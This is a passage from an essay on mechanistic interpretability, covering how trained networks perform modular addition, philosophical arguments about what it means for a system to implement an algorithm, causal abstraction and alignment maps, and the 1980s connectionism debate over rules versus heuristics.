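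This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, and it rules out some alternatives, such as a stored table of answers. But the definition of an approximate coset is very permissive, with no useful limit on how many neighbours a coset may include. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit with a wave-shaped response satisfies their main theorem about cosets. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits can carry out the shared template in very different ways, and in an appendix they place the template at Marr's computational level. Two networks could therefore share the template without being strongly equivalent.

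Later that year, largely the same group made the bolder claim that the clock does not occur in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza, grouped the first-layer units by frequency, and plotted each group's inputs for all pairs of numbers. If the angles had already been added, the points should have formed a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks, with both kinds of attention.

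When a plain network received the two vectors side by side, without adding them, its points instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of the two numbers separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still consider this the same kind of representation, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. By that reasoning, however, a network that keeps $a$ and $b$ separate counts as similar to one that has already averaged them.

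Other researchers have not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits the remainder account with unifying the known algorithms for addition, but also cites the pizza algorithm as proof that the task has several solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as running the clock algorithm.

### What the MLP layer does

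In early work, Nanda's group described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer computed one from the other. Zhong and colleagues checked that the layer doubled the angle by running it on every pair of inputs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do not consider this an explanation of the layer, since a list of all its outputs would contain as much information. They wanted an account that would let someone bound the layer's errors from its weights, without trying all the inputs.

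They found that most units in a pizza network's MLP layer have a preferred direction, and that each such unit's effect on the output points at twice that angle. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is at 210°. Units that prefer 210° respond most and raise the score of answers near 420°, which is 2 o'clock. Units that prefer 180° or 240° respond less, and raise the scores of answers near 12 and 4 respectively. The effects of these two groups balance on either side of 2, so the total points to 2.

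With infinitely many units, evenly spread, the total would be an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right)\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Here $\phi$ gives a unit's preferred direction. A real layer has finitely many units, 512 in this case, and each contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of these areas differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 per cent. The error bound they proved from the weights was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but it held for every input.

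The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of angles also held closely for all the main frequencies.

Yip and colleagues also found that the overall scores of their supposed pizza network fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's, with $R^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit). The absolute-value part of the units followed the pizza formula. But most units also responded weakly at twice their main frequency, and this second response raised the right answer's score just where the pizza's factor made it small. Someone who looked only at the overall scores might have concluded that the network ran the clock algorithm.

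A later experiment blurs the distinction further. Zhong and colleagues had identified the key difference as the operation each algorithm requires, which is multiplication for the clock and absolute values for the pizza. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a plain network with $p = 23$, then replaced the function $\max(0, x)$ in its units without changing the weights. The network still got every sum right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but did no better than guessing with $x$ or $x^3$.

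Squaring a sum produces a product, since $(x + y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$. The same weights can therefore work by absolute values or by multiplication. If the operation defines the algorithm, the swap turned a pizza into something closer to a clock. But Zhong and colleagues also proposed the distance factor as the defining feature of the pizza, and this factor remains after the swap, in squared form. By this criterion, the network with $x^2$ is still a kind of pizza. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, in an idealised network that uses every frequency, the factor raises the scores of two wrong answers. For 8 + 6 with $p = 23$, the right answer is 14, and there are smaller peaks at 16 (8 + 8) and 12 (6 + 6).

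### Choosing a grain

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes a model's grain, the size of the parts it describes, from its correctness. One can describe the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as three regions or as many layers and types of cell. The coarser description leaves things out but is not false. Similarly, a network can run both the pizza algorithm and the approximate remainder algorithm, where the first describes the network in more detail.

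Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than grain. According to the clock account, the network adds the angles before the MLP layer, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found midpoints there. The two descriptions have about the same grain, so they can't both be correct for the same layer. Further experiments could settle which one is correct, but not whether two networks that share only the remainder template run "the same algorithm".

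Pylyshyn would choose the level of detail by finding the system's basic operations. Nobody can look these up for people, but we already know them for a network because its designers chose them. At that level, though, two networks with slightly different weights go through different steps, so almost no two trained networks would run the same algorithm. Researchers need a coarser description, and the list of operations doesn't determine which one.

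A better reason for choosing a grain is what someone wants to predict or change. Weiskopf holds that a model explains more if it answers more questions about how things would have gone under other conditions. The remainder account is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need when $n$ is ten times larger. But to predict which sums will fail when a researcher removes all but one circle, one needs to know whether the network averages the points or adds the angles. To guarantee a limit on the errors without running every sum, one needs the account of individual units.

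It therefore makes sense to use the coarsest description that gets the relevant predictions right, and to say which predictions those are when claiming that two systems run the same algorithm. A finer description is justified only if experiments support its extra detail. If a network computes a midpoint, for example, then moving that midpoint from 210° to 240° should change its answer from 2 to 4. Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise.

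## What makes it true that a network implements an algorithm?

To test whether a network computes a midpoint, a researcher first has to decide which pattern of activation counts as the midpoint. Philosophers faced the same choice when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Some argued that if any matching of physical states to program states is allowed, every object runs every program.

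### The rock and the wall

A finite automaton is a simple machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton's rule takes it from state A to state B and from B back to A, so that it runs A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it warms in the sun and its atoms keep moving. Call its states over four seconds $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4$. If we define "A" as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and "B" as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. Other definitions would take it through the states of any other automaton. John Searle argued in 1992 that, on the usual definition of running a program, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must have the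 program's structure.

Philosophers call these triviality arguments. If they are right, it is trivially true that a child carries when adding 37 and 25, because the same is true of the child's chair. Many philosophers have responded that implementing an algorithm requires more than a match between two sequences of states.

David Chalmers gave a well-known causal answer in 1996. Putnam's definitions cover only a single run that has already happened. But the rule "A leads to B" also concerns what the machine would do if it were in A at some other time, so Chalmers required the physical system to obey the rule in those cases too. He found this requirement too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial would still count as implementing any automaton that takes no inputs. The dial's unused positions provide spare states, which one can label as the states in runs that never happened.

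Chalmers therefore also required the system to have the right parts. In his "combinatorial-state automaton", a state is a list of values, such as the digits of a sum and the carry, and each value must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. Thirty parts that can each be on or off have over a billion combinations, and every combination must lead to the right next state. A cash register can meet a requirement like this, but a rock is very unlikely to.

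### Interventions on a circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, agree with Chalmers that implementing an algorithm means mirroring its causal structure. They think he left open which ways of matching a system's parts to the algorithm's variables we should allow, and they use the theory of causal abstraction to pose that question precisely.

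The theory describes both the algorithm and the physical system as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. The theory's main example comes from a task that David Premack used with chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two stars and two moons get a "yes", because both pairs match. A star with a moon and a sun with a cloud also get a "yes", because neither pair matches. Two stars and a sun with a cloud get a "no". Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with the help of explicit symbols, but pigeons have not succeeded in tests.

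One obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. As a circuit, it has four inputs $A_1, \dots, A_4$, each 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate $B_1$ compares $A_1$ with $A_2$, gate $B_2$ compares $A_3$ with $A_4$, and gate $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$ to give the answer.

An intervention on the circuit replaces a mechanism. For example, fixing $B_2$ at 1 makes the rest of the circuit behave as if the second pair matched, whatever the values of $A_3$ and $A_4$. An interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it would have had on a different input. In a neural network, this is called activation patching.

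Now let $L$ be the low-level system, such as a network, and $H$ the high-level algorithm. Let $i$ be an intervention on $L$. Running a model means computing the values of all its variables. We also need two translations: $\tau$ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention in the permitted set,

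$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing something in the network, letting it run, and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating the change first and then running the algorithm with it.

This condition ensures that the two models agree under matching interventions, but it doesn't locate the algorithm's variables in the network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a stricter relation called constructive abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, no two groups overlap, and a fixed rule determines the variable's value from the values in its group. Network variables outside these groups are ignored.

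### A small network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network that meets the stricter condition. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output unit. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. Their sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ is the size of the difference within the second. The second hidden layer computes $\max(0, p - q)$, $\max(0, q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative total with 0:

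$$y = \max(0,\ |p - q| - 0.99(p + q))$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no":

| Pairs | Total before the cut-off at 0 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only one matches | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | No |
| Neither matches | 0 − 1.98 | 0 | Yes |

The weights must be negative, because with a weight of +0.99 the output when neither pair matches would be 1.98, which means "no". Negative weights also allow the network to handle numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, the numbers in (3, 1) differ by 2 and those in (5, 4) differ by 1, so $|p - q|$ is 1, and subtracting 0.99 × 3 brings the output back to 0.

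The alignment between the two models matches $B_1$ with the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$, $B_2$ with $\{h_3, h_4\}$, and $C$ with the output. It leaves out the second hidden layer. $B_1$ and $B_2$ each have the value 1 if the two units in the matching group are equal.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the circuit sets $B_1$ to 1 and $B_2$ to 0, and answers "no". The network's first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and its output is 0.01, which also means "no". The interchange uses a second input, (1, 0, 1, 1), whose second pair matches. The network's first hidden layer on this input is (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying the last two of these values into the original run changes its hidden layer from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0, 0). The output falls to 0, so the network now answers "yes". In the circuit, the same interchange sets $B_2$ to 1 while $B_1$ stays at 1, and the answer also changes to "yes". Both inputs get a "no"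 when run normally, so the interchange did not simply copy one run's answer into the other.

There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to pair an original input with one to copy from. The network agrees with the circuit on all 256, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. Matching $B_2$ with $h_4$ alone would be a wrong alignment. The interchange above would still work, but on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the unit that registers the difference is $h_3$, so changing $h_4$ to 0 leaves the answer at "no" when the circuit predicts "yes". This alignment succeeds in only 176 of the 256 cases, or 69 per cent.

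### Why trained networks need a rotation

Training rarely produces separate groups of units for each variable. When Atticus Geiger and others looked for this circuit in a network that had learned the task from examples, they could not find such groups for $B_1$ and $B_2$. The connectionists of the 1980s would have expected this, since their own trained networks usually spread information over units that also carried other information.

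It may be impossible to change one variable alone by copying units from one run into another. Suppose that a network stores the values $b_1$ and $b_2$ of the two comparisons in two units, $u = b_1 + b_2$ and $v = b_1 - b_2$. In the original run, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, so the units are at (1, 1). In the other run, $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$, so they are at (1, −1). Copying only $b_2$ from the other run into the original should put the units at (2, 0). No choice of units does this, because copying $u$ changes nothing, and copying $v$, with or without $u$, gives (1, −1), which also changes $b_1$.

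The information lies along the diagonals, however. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, which depends only on $b_1$, and the other is $(v - u)/\sqrt{2}$, which depends only on $b_2$. Copying the second coordinate and rotating the axes back puts the units at (2, 0), as required. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the general procedure as rotating both sets of activations, swapping the relevant subspace, and rotating back before the network continues.

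In a layer with thousands of units, nobody can find the right rotation by eye. Distributed alignment search learns it. The researcher writes down an algorithm, chooses a layer, and decides how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an original input and another input to copy from.
2. Perform the interchange on the algorithm and note the answer it gives.
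3. Perform the matching interchange on the network, using the current rotation, and measure how far the network's output is from that answer.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, leaving the network's weights alone.

The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Using a rotation, Geiger's group did find the two-comparison circuit in the network that had learned the same-different task.

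The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes the activations before we divide them into groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted re-description. So whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which re-descriptions we permit.

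Geiger and colleagues show how strange the results can be with a second circuit for the same task. Its gate $D_1$ compares the first pair, while $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies $D_2$, and $D_1$ has no effect on anything. But if we define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise, this invertible re-description turns the circuit into the original one. Setting $B_1$ to 0 then means fixing $D_1$ at 0 and rebuilding $D_2$ so that it outputs 1 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ. The experimenter has to build the missing step into the circuit in order to intervene on it. Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people would deny that the second circuit really runs the two-step algorithm.

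### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if an alignment map can be any invertible function, a network implements every algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
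- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a large network. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding.

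Addition shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose that a network has memorised the answers to all sums of two-digit numbers and never carries. Because each sum produces its own activations, a sufficiently complicated function can map the activations for 37 + 25 to the label "carry: 1". We replace this label with "carry: 0", taken from a sum that needs no carry. An algorithm that carries would then give 52 instead of 62. The alignment map has to turn the altered description back into activations, and these can be ones that make the network output 52. Such activations exist, since the network can answer 27 + 25. The experiment succeeds, and a researcher who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that the network carries, even though the information about how to carry is all in the alignment map.

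The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with several layers. For the same-different task, they used a small network that was right over 99 per cent of the time. With rotations, the two-comparison algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With the more complex maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons were made.

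The results for untrained networks are more troubling. A network with random weights can't do the same-different task, yet the most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent. For language, the researchers used a version of Wang and colleagues' task, in which a model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names were repeated in the same order or reversed. They tested it on models from Pythia, an openly available family of language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. With complex maps, accuracy was 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size tested.

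The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so it does not predict these last results. The alignment map probably learned to do the task itself, since a map with many layers is a neural network, trained here to make the outputs match the algorithm's. A random network keeps different inputs distinct without organising them, which leaves the map enough information to learn the task.

The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object in the same-different task and does everything else in a single later step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, about as good as guessing, with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the maps were too weak to use it. Existence proofs of this kind can therefore be a poor guide to experimental results.

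### The same form as Anderson's argument

This is close to Anderson's mimicry argument, in which a rival theory converts its states into the first theory's format and back. An interchange with an alignment map $\phi$ has the same shape:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{original}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

In both cases, the re-coding can contain as much computation as it needs to.

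But Anderson could design the rival theory's processes freely, and he had to match only behaviour. Researchers who study a trained network can't redesign it, and they test their hypotheses by changing its internal states. Anderson expected that looking inside the system would help to decide between rival theories. The newer theorem shows that even unlimited access to a network's internal states doesn't settle which algorithm it implements, unless we also restrict how researchers may describe those states.

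Hayes-Roth objected that real rival theories often have no invertible function connecting their states, because one theory discards information. The corresponding objection here concerns the second of the five conditions, which the hand-built network for the same-different task fails. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) produce identical activations in its first hidden layer, so no alignment map, however complicated, could recover the first input's value from that layer or any later one. Discarded information is good evidence that a network doesn't implement some algorithms, but this evidence is less useful for transformers, which seem to discard very little.

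### Several algorithms in one small network

The problem can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every candidate. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then matched each intermediate variable of an algorithm with a set of units, without any rotation.

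XOR can be computed by several algorithms that use different intermediate features. Méloux and colleagues tested only two of them on this network, and both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Each algorithm could also be mapped onto the network in more than one place. When they started from circuits instead, they found many parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and several consistent interpretations of what the units in a given part did.

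They count two explanations as incompatible only if both explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, yet name different algorithms or different locations. This excludes harmless cases in which one description is coarser than another. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, which allow 16 interchanges for each variable. A larger task has more inputs on which rival algorithms could give different results, just as a second subtraction problem can distinguish two bugs that produce the same answer on the first. But it also has many more rival algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ambiguity increases or decreases with task size.

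Méloux and colleagues leave open whether we need a unique explanation at all. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might be content with any explanation that works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), however, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's behaviour on a given set of inputs has a single ideal explanation, in terms of the structure the network has learned. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. This definition rightly rules out explanations that match only the outputs. But a step such as "the second pair matches" is not a vector of activations, so we need a map to compare the two, and the definition needs a rule about which maps to allow.

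### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest rule is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. One reason to adopt it is that the linear representation hypothesis has had many successes. Another is that, in the experiments on Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex maps were almost perfectly accurate from the start.

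Sutter and colleagues find this encouraging but say that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may have computed part of the answer. Small recurrent networks with onion representations also show that a network can use information that no linear map separates. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss such cases, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who used probes had faced the same trade-off between power and accuracy and never agreed on a solution.

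How much this matters in practice depends on how common non-linear representations are. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. The circles that represent days and months are not an exception, because a rotation can isolate the plane each circle lies in.

A newer result shows that linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that uses singular verbs with singular subjects, and ask whether a researcher could "discover" that it chooses "is" or "are" by the subject's gender, which no competent model does. Suppose one direction in the model's activations represents gender, with a value of −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and another controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "Man" and "woman"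 are both singular, so both have a value of −1 on the verb direction. Their activations are therefore (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

Suppose the alignment map picks out the diagonal between these two directions, and we copy the position along it from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence. The two sentences differ in this position only because of gender, but moving along the diagonal changes both coordinates equally. Both rise by 3, taking the activations from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model now writes "The man next to the counter are". The interchange has linked two directions that are unrelated when the model runs normally. The paper calls the result a parasite feature and proves that such features exist under fairly general conditions for linear maps, and under stricter ones for rotations.

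The researchers found this gender feature in a Pythia model using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. They then tested a hypothesis that people had taken seriously, that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B represents a carry when it adds two-digit numbers. Earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to find it. For example, copying the supposed carry from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81, and changes of this kind generally occurred.

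Several checks suggest that this was a parasite too. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the change in the answer depended on an orthogonal one. In genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The researchers could also link the same carry information to changes in the answer of amounts other than 10, which a real carry should not produce. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace from the model, it still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. The direction that had passed the interchange test was therefore not necessary for adding, though other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal, and the model may represent a carry somewhere else.

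Calling a feature parasitic requires judging that the two directions are causally independent, and the researchers admit that causal independence is hard to define for a deep network. Anyone who knows English can make this judgement for gender and verb number. For less familiar tasks, the researchers suggest checking whether moving along one direction affects the boundary between outputs along the other.

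### Asking first what the states represent

Another reply is that implementing an algorithm requires states with the right content as well as the right causal structure. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have looked to representation to narrow down the possible implementations. On this view, we could reject the memorising network's supposed carry because nothing in it represents a carry, even if an alignment map can match its activations to one.

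This works only if we can find out what a state represents without first deciding which algorithm the system runs. Geiger and colleagues doubt that we usually can. Many theories of content hold that what an internal state represents depends partly on its causal role, including what normally produces it and what it affects. The state that corresponds to $B_2$ means "the second pair matches" because of its place in the algorithm. If we allow very flexible maps, we will find too many algorithms, and therefore too many representations.

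The possibility of error raises a related problem. Suppose a network matches the same-different circuit except on one pair of objects, which it treats as matching although they differ. We would like to say that the network misrepresents that pair, but it also perfectly implements a slightly different circuit, with the exception built into $B_2$. On this second description, it makes no error in carrying out its algorithm. To say that it misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler circuit even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may predict more, or that the wider system may treat the odd response as a mistake and tend to correct it.

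Harding's criteria still help rule out parasites. A direction that registers gender carries information, but her second criterion requires the system to use that information for the task, and the model doesn't normally use gender to choose between "is" and "are". Similarly, removing the supposed carry from Llama has only a small effect, which is evidence that the model doesn't use it. But an extra experiment is what rules out the false claim, and a researcher could run it without any theory of content.

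### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a permissive definition of implementation. If a map lets someone control a network exactly as an algorithm predicts, and change one variable without disturbing the others, they see no reason to deny that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they hold that not every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

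Separating the two is reasonable, although the first concession is generous. Someone who knows that 37 + 25 without the carry is 52 can make any calculator display 52 by typing it in. They have perfect control of the display, but that control depends entirely on what they know. With a complicated alignment map, someone can control a random network in much the same way.

To judge whether an algorithm explains a system, Geiger and colleagues ask what the algorithm lets us predict. Suppose a child has done the same-different task with shapes and faces, and we propose that the child uses the two-comparison circuit. If the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed at the task with arrows, because only the inputs to the circuit have changed. If the child fails, we were wrong to credit the child with a general comparison of "same" and "different". People who explain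 a system usually want to predict what it will do in untested cases, and sometimes what it will learn next.

By this standard, many of the suspicious alignments do badly. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on sentences with other names. The map had learned about particular names, not the order in which names occur. Ordinary testing on new sentences had not revealed this because those sentences reused the same names. A good test therefore has to change something irrelevant to the algorithm.

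Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide positive evidence. They tried to predict from a model's internal states whether it would answer correctly in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the model represents the algorithm's key variables on a given input, and another predicts correctness from the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a new version might state the price in Turkish lira. An algorithm for comparing numbers should not depend on the currency, so checking whether the model processes the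 new price with the same algorithm helps predict whether it will answer correctly.

These methods used only linear maps, so the results also give some practical support to the first reply. If a map picks out variables the network uses, those variables should take the right values on new inputs without further training. There is no reason to expect this of a map that does the computation itself.

Parasite features are harder to exclude by testing on new inputs. The supposed carry in Llama worked on sums outside the alignment map's training data, and a direction for gender should be just as stable across new sentences. These features can be exposed by testing what else would follow if the model used them. If a model chose verbs by gender, it would write "The woman next to the counter are" without any intervention, and it doesn't. If Llama relied on the supposed carry, removing it should cause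 errors in sums that need a carry, such as 27 + 64, but not in sums that don't, such as 18 + 11. A claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore hold up in experiments other than the one used to train the alignment map.

Even a well-supported claim that a network implements an algorithm needs to specify the range of inputs it covers. A network could implement the two-comparison circuit for shapes and faces but use memorised answers for arrows. The interchange experiments on shapes would succeed just as well as if the network used one method for all inputs.

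## Do trained networks follow general rules or many special-purpose heuristics?

A child who can work out 37 + 25 can usually work out 52 + 16 without having seen it before, which suggests that the child has learned a general rule. A network that gives the same answers may instead have learned thousands of narrow regularities that together cover most of the inputs it has been tested on. Psychologists and philosophers argued about these two possibilities in the 1980s, when networks had only a few hundred units.

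### The past tense

English-speaking children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they start by memorising words, then discover the rule "add -ed to the stem" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that followed a similar course without that rule built in. Its 460 input units represented the sounds of a verb's stem, each sound together with its neighbours, and connected directly to 460 output units that represented the past tense in the same way.

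Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had been getting right, but recovered with more training. They concluded that children's behaviour could fit a rule even if no rule existed in the child's mind.

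In a 1988 reply, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the dip in performance came from suddenly adding hundreds of regular verbs to the training data, and argued that children's vocabularies don't grow like that. The network also made mistakes no child would make, such as giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because its only input was a verb's sound, it could not give different past tenses to "ring" and "wring", which sound the same but become "rang" and "wrung".

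Their deeper objection was that the network had no variable. In the rule "add -ed to the stem", the word "stem" can stand for any verb, so a speaker can apply the rule to a verb that sounds like nothing they have heard before. The network could only associate sounds with sounds. Pinker and Prince accepted something like this for irregular verbs, where people do extend patterns by similarity (as in "sneak" and "snuck"), but not for regular ones.

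Some of these faults were specific to one early design. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network on the same problem, and it learned nearly all its training verbs and produced the right form for most new regular ones. But when Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019) compared the output of such networks with people's judgements of invented verbs, the match varied a good deal with the networks' random starting weights.

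### Dogs chase cats, cats chase dogs

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument, also in 1988. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can understand "cats chase dogs", a property of thought they called systematicity. A system of symbols has this property automatically, because both thoughts arrange the same three symbols differently, and any process that can handle one arrangement can handle the other.

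A network can also have this property, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that it need not. One could just as easily build a network with a unit for the first thought and none for the second, so if human minds were networks of this kind, it would be a mystery why we never meet people who understand only one of the two sentences. A network builder could avoid the problem by giving the network internal parts that stand for dogs, cats and chasing, and processes that respond to how these parts are arranged. But then, they said, the network would merely implement a symbolic mind, much as transistors implement a program, and psychologists could go on studying the symbols.

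Paul Smolensky rejected both options, arguing that the real processes take place among units that don't individually represent anything we have a word for. He held that symbolic rules describe these processes approximately, as Newton's laws approximately describe objects made of particles that obey quantum mechanics. He accepted that people sometimes follow explicit rules, as when a beginner works through written instructions, but he believed that skilled and intuitive thought worked differently.

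He also showed how a network could store structure without giving each part its own units. One multiplies a vector for each word by a vector for its role in the sentence and adds up the results:

$$v = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the word, $r_i$ is its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. In a toy version with two units, let "dogs" be 3 and "cats" be 5. Let the role of chaser be (1, 1) and the role of chased be (1, −1). "Dogs chase cats" is then 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (8, −2), and "cats chase dogs" is (8, 2). Neither unit alone represents "dogs", but half the sum of the two units always gives the chaser, and half their difference gives the chased.

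Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the 3 and the 5 are not really present in (8, −2). They argued that only the total exists in the network, so the parts can't cause anything. This was hard to test at the time, but researchers can now change one part of such a total and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

### Function, range and variables

Pinker and Prince criticized the past-tense network for giving wrong answers, for failing on unfamiliar verbs and for having no variable. A system can have one of these faults without having all three, though both sides tended to treat them as one. A child who borrows in subtraction but never reduces the next column has a general procedure and keeps the digits separate, yet computes the wrong function. A table of all the sums below one hundred computes the right function but is useless beyond that range. Someone who lays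 two sticks end to end can add lengths of any size, with nothing that corresponds to a digit or a carry.

So there are separate questions about which function a network computes, how far beyond its training data it continues to compute that function, and whether separate internal states carry the parts of the computation. Behavioural tests can settle the first two for the range of inputs tested, but the third requires examining the network's internal states. Geiger and colleagues make a related distinction when they exclude purely mathematical definitions of a function from their computational models, because such a definition specifies a function without describing any causal process.

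### A bag of heuristics

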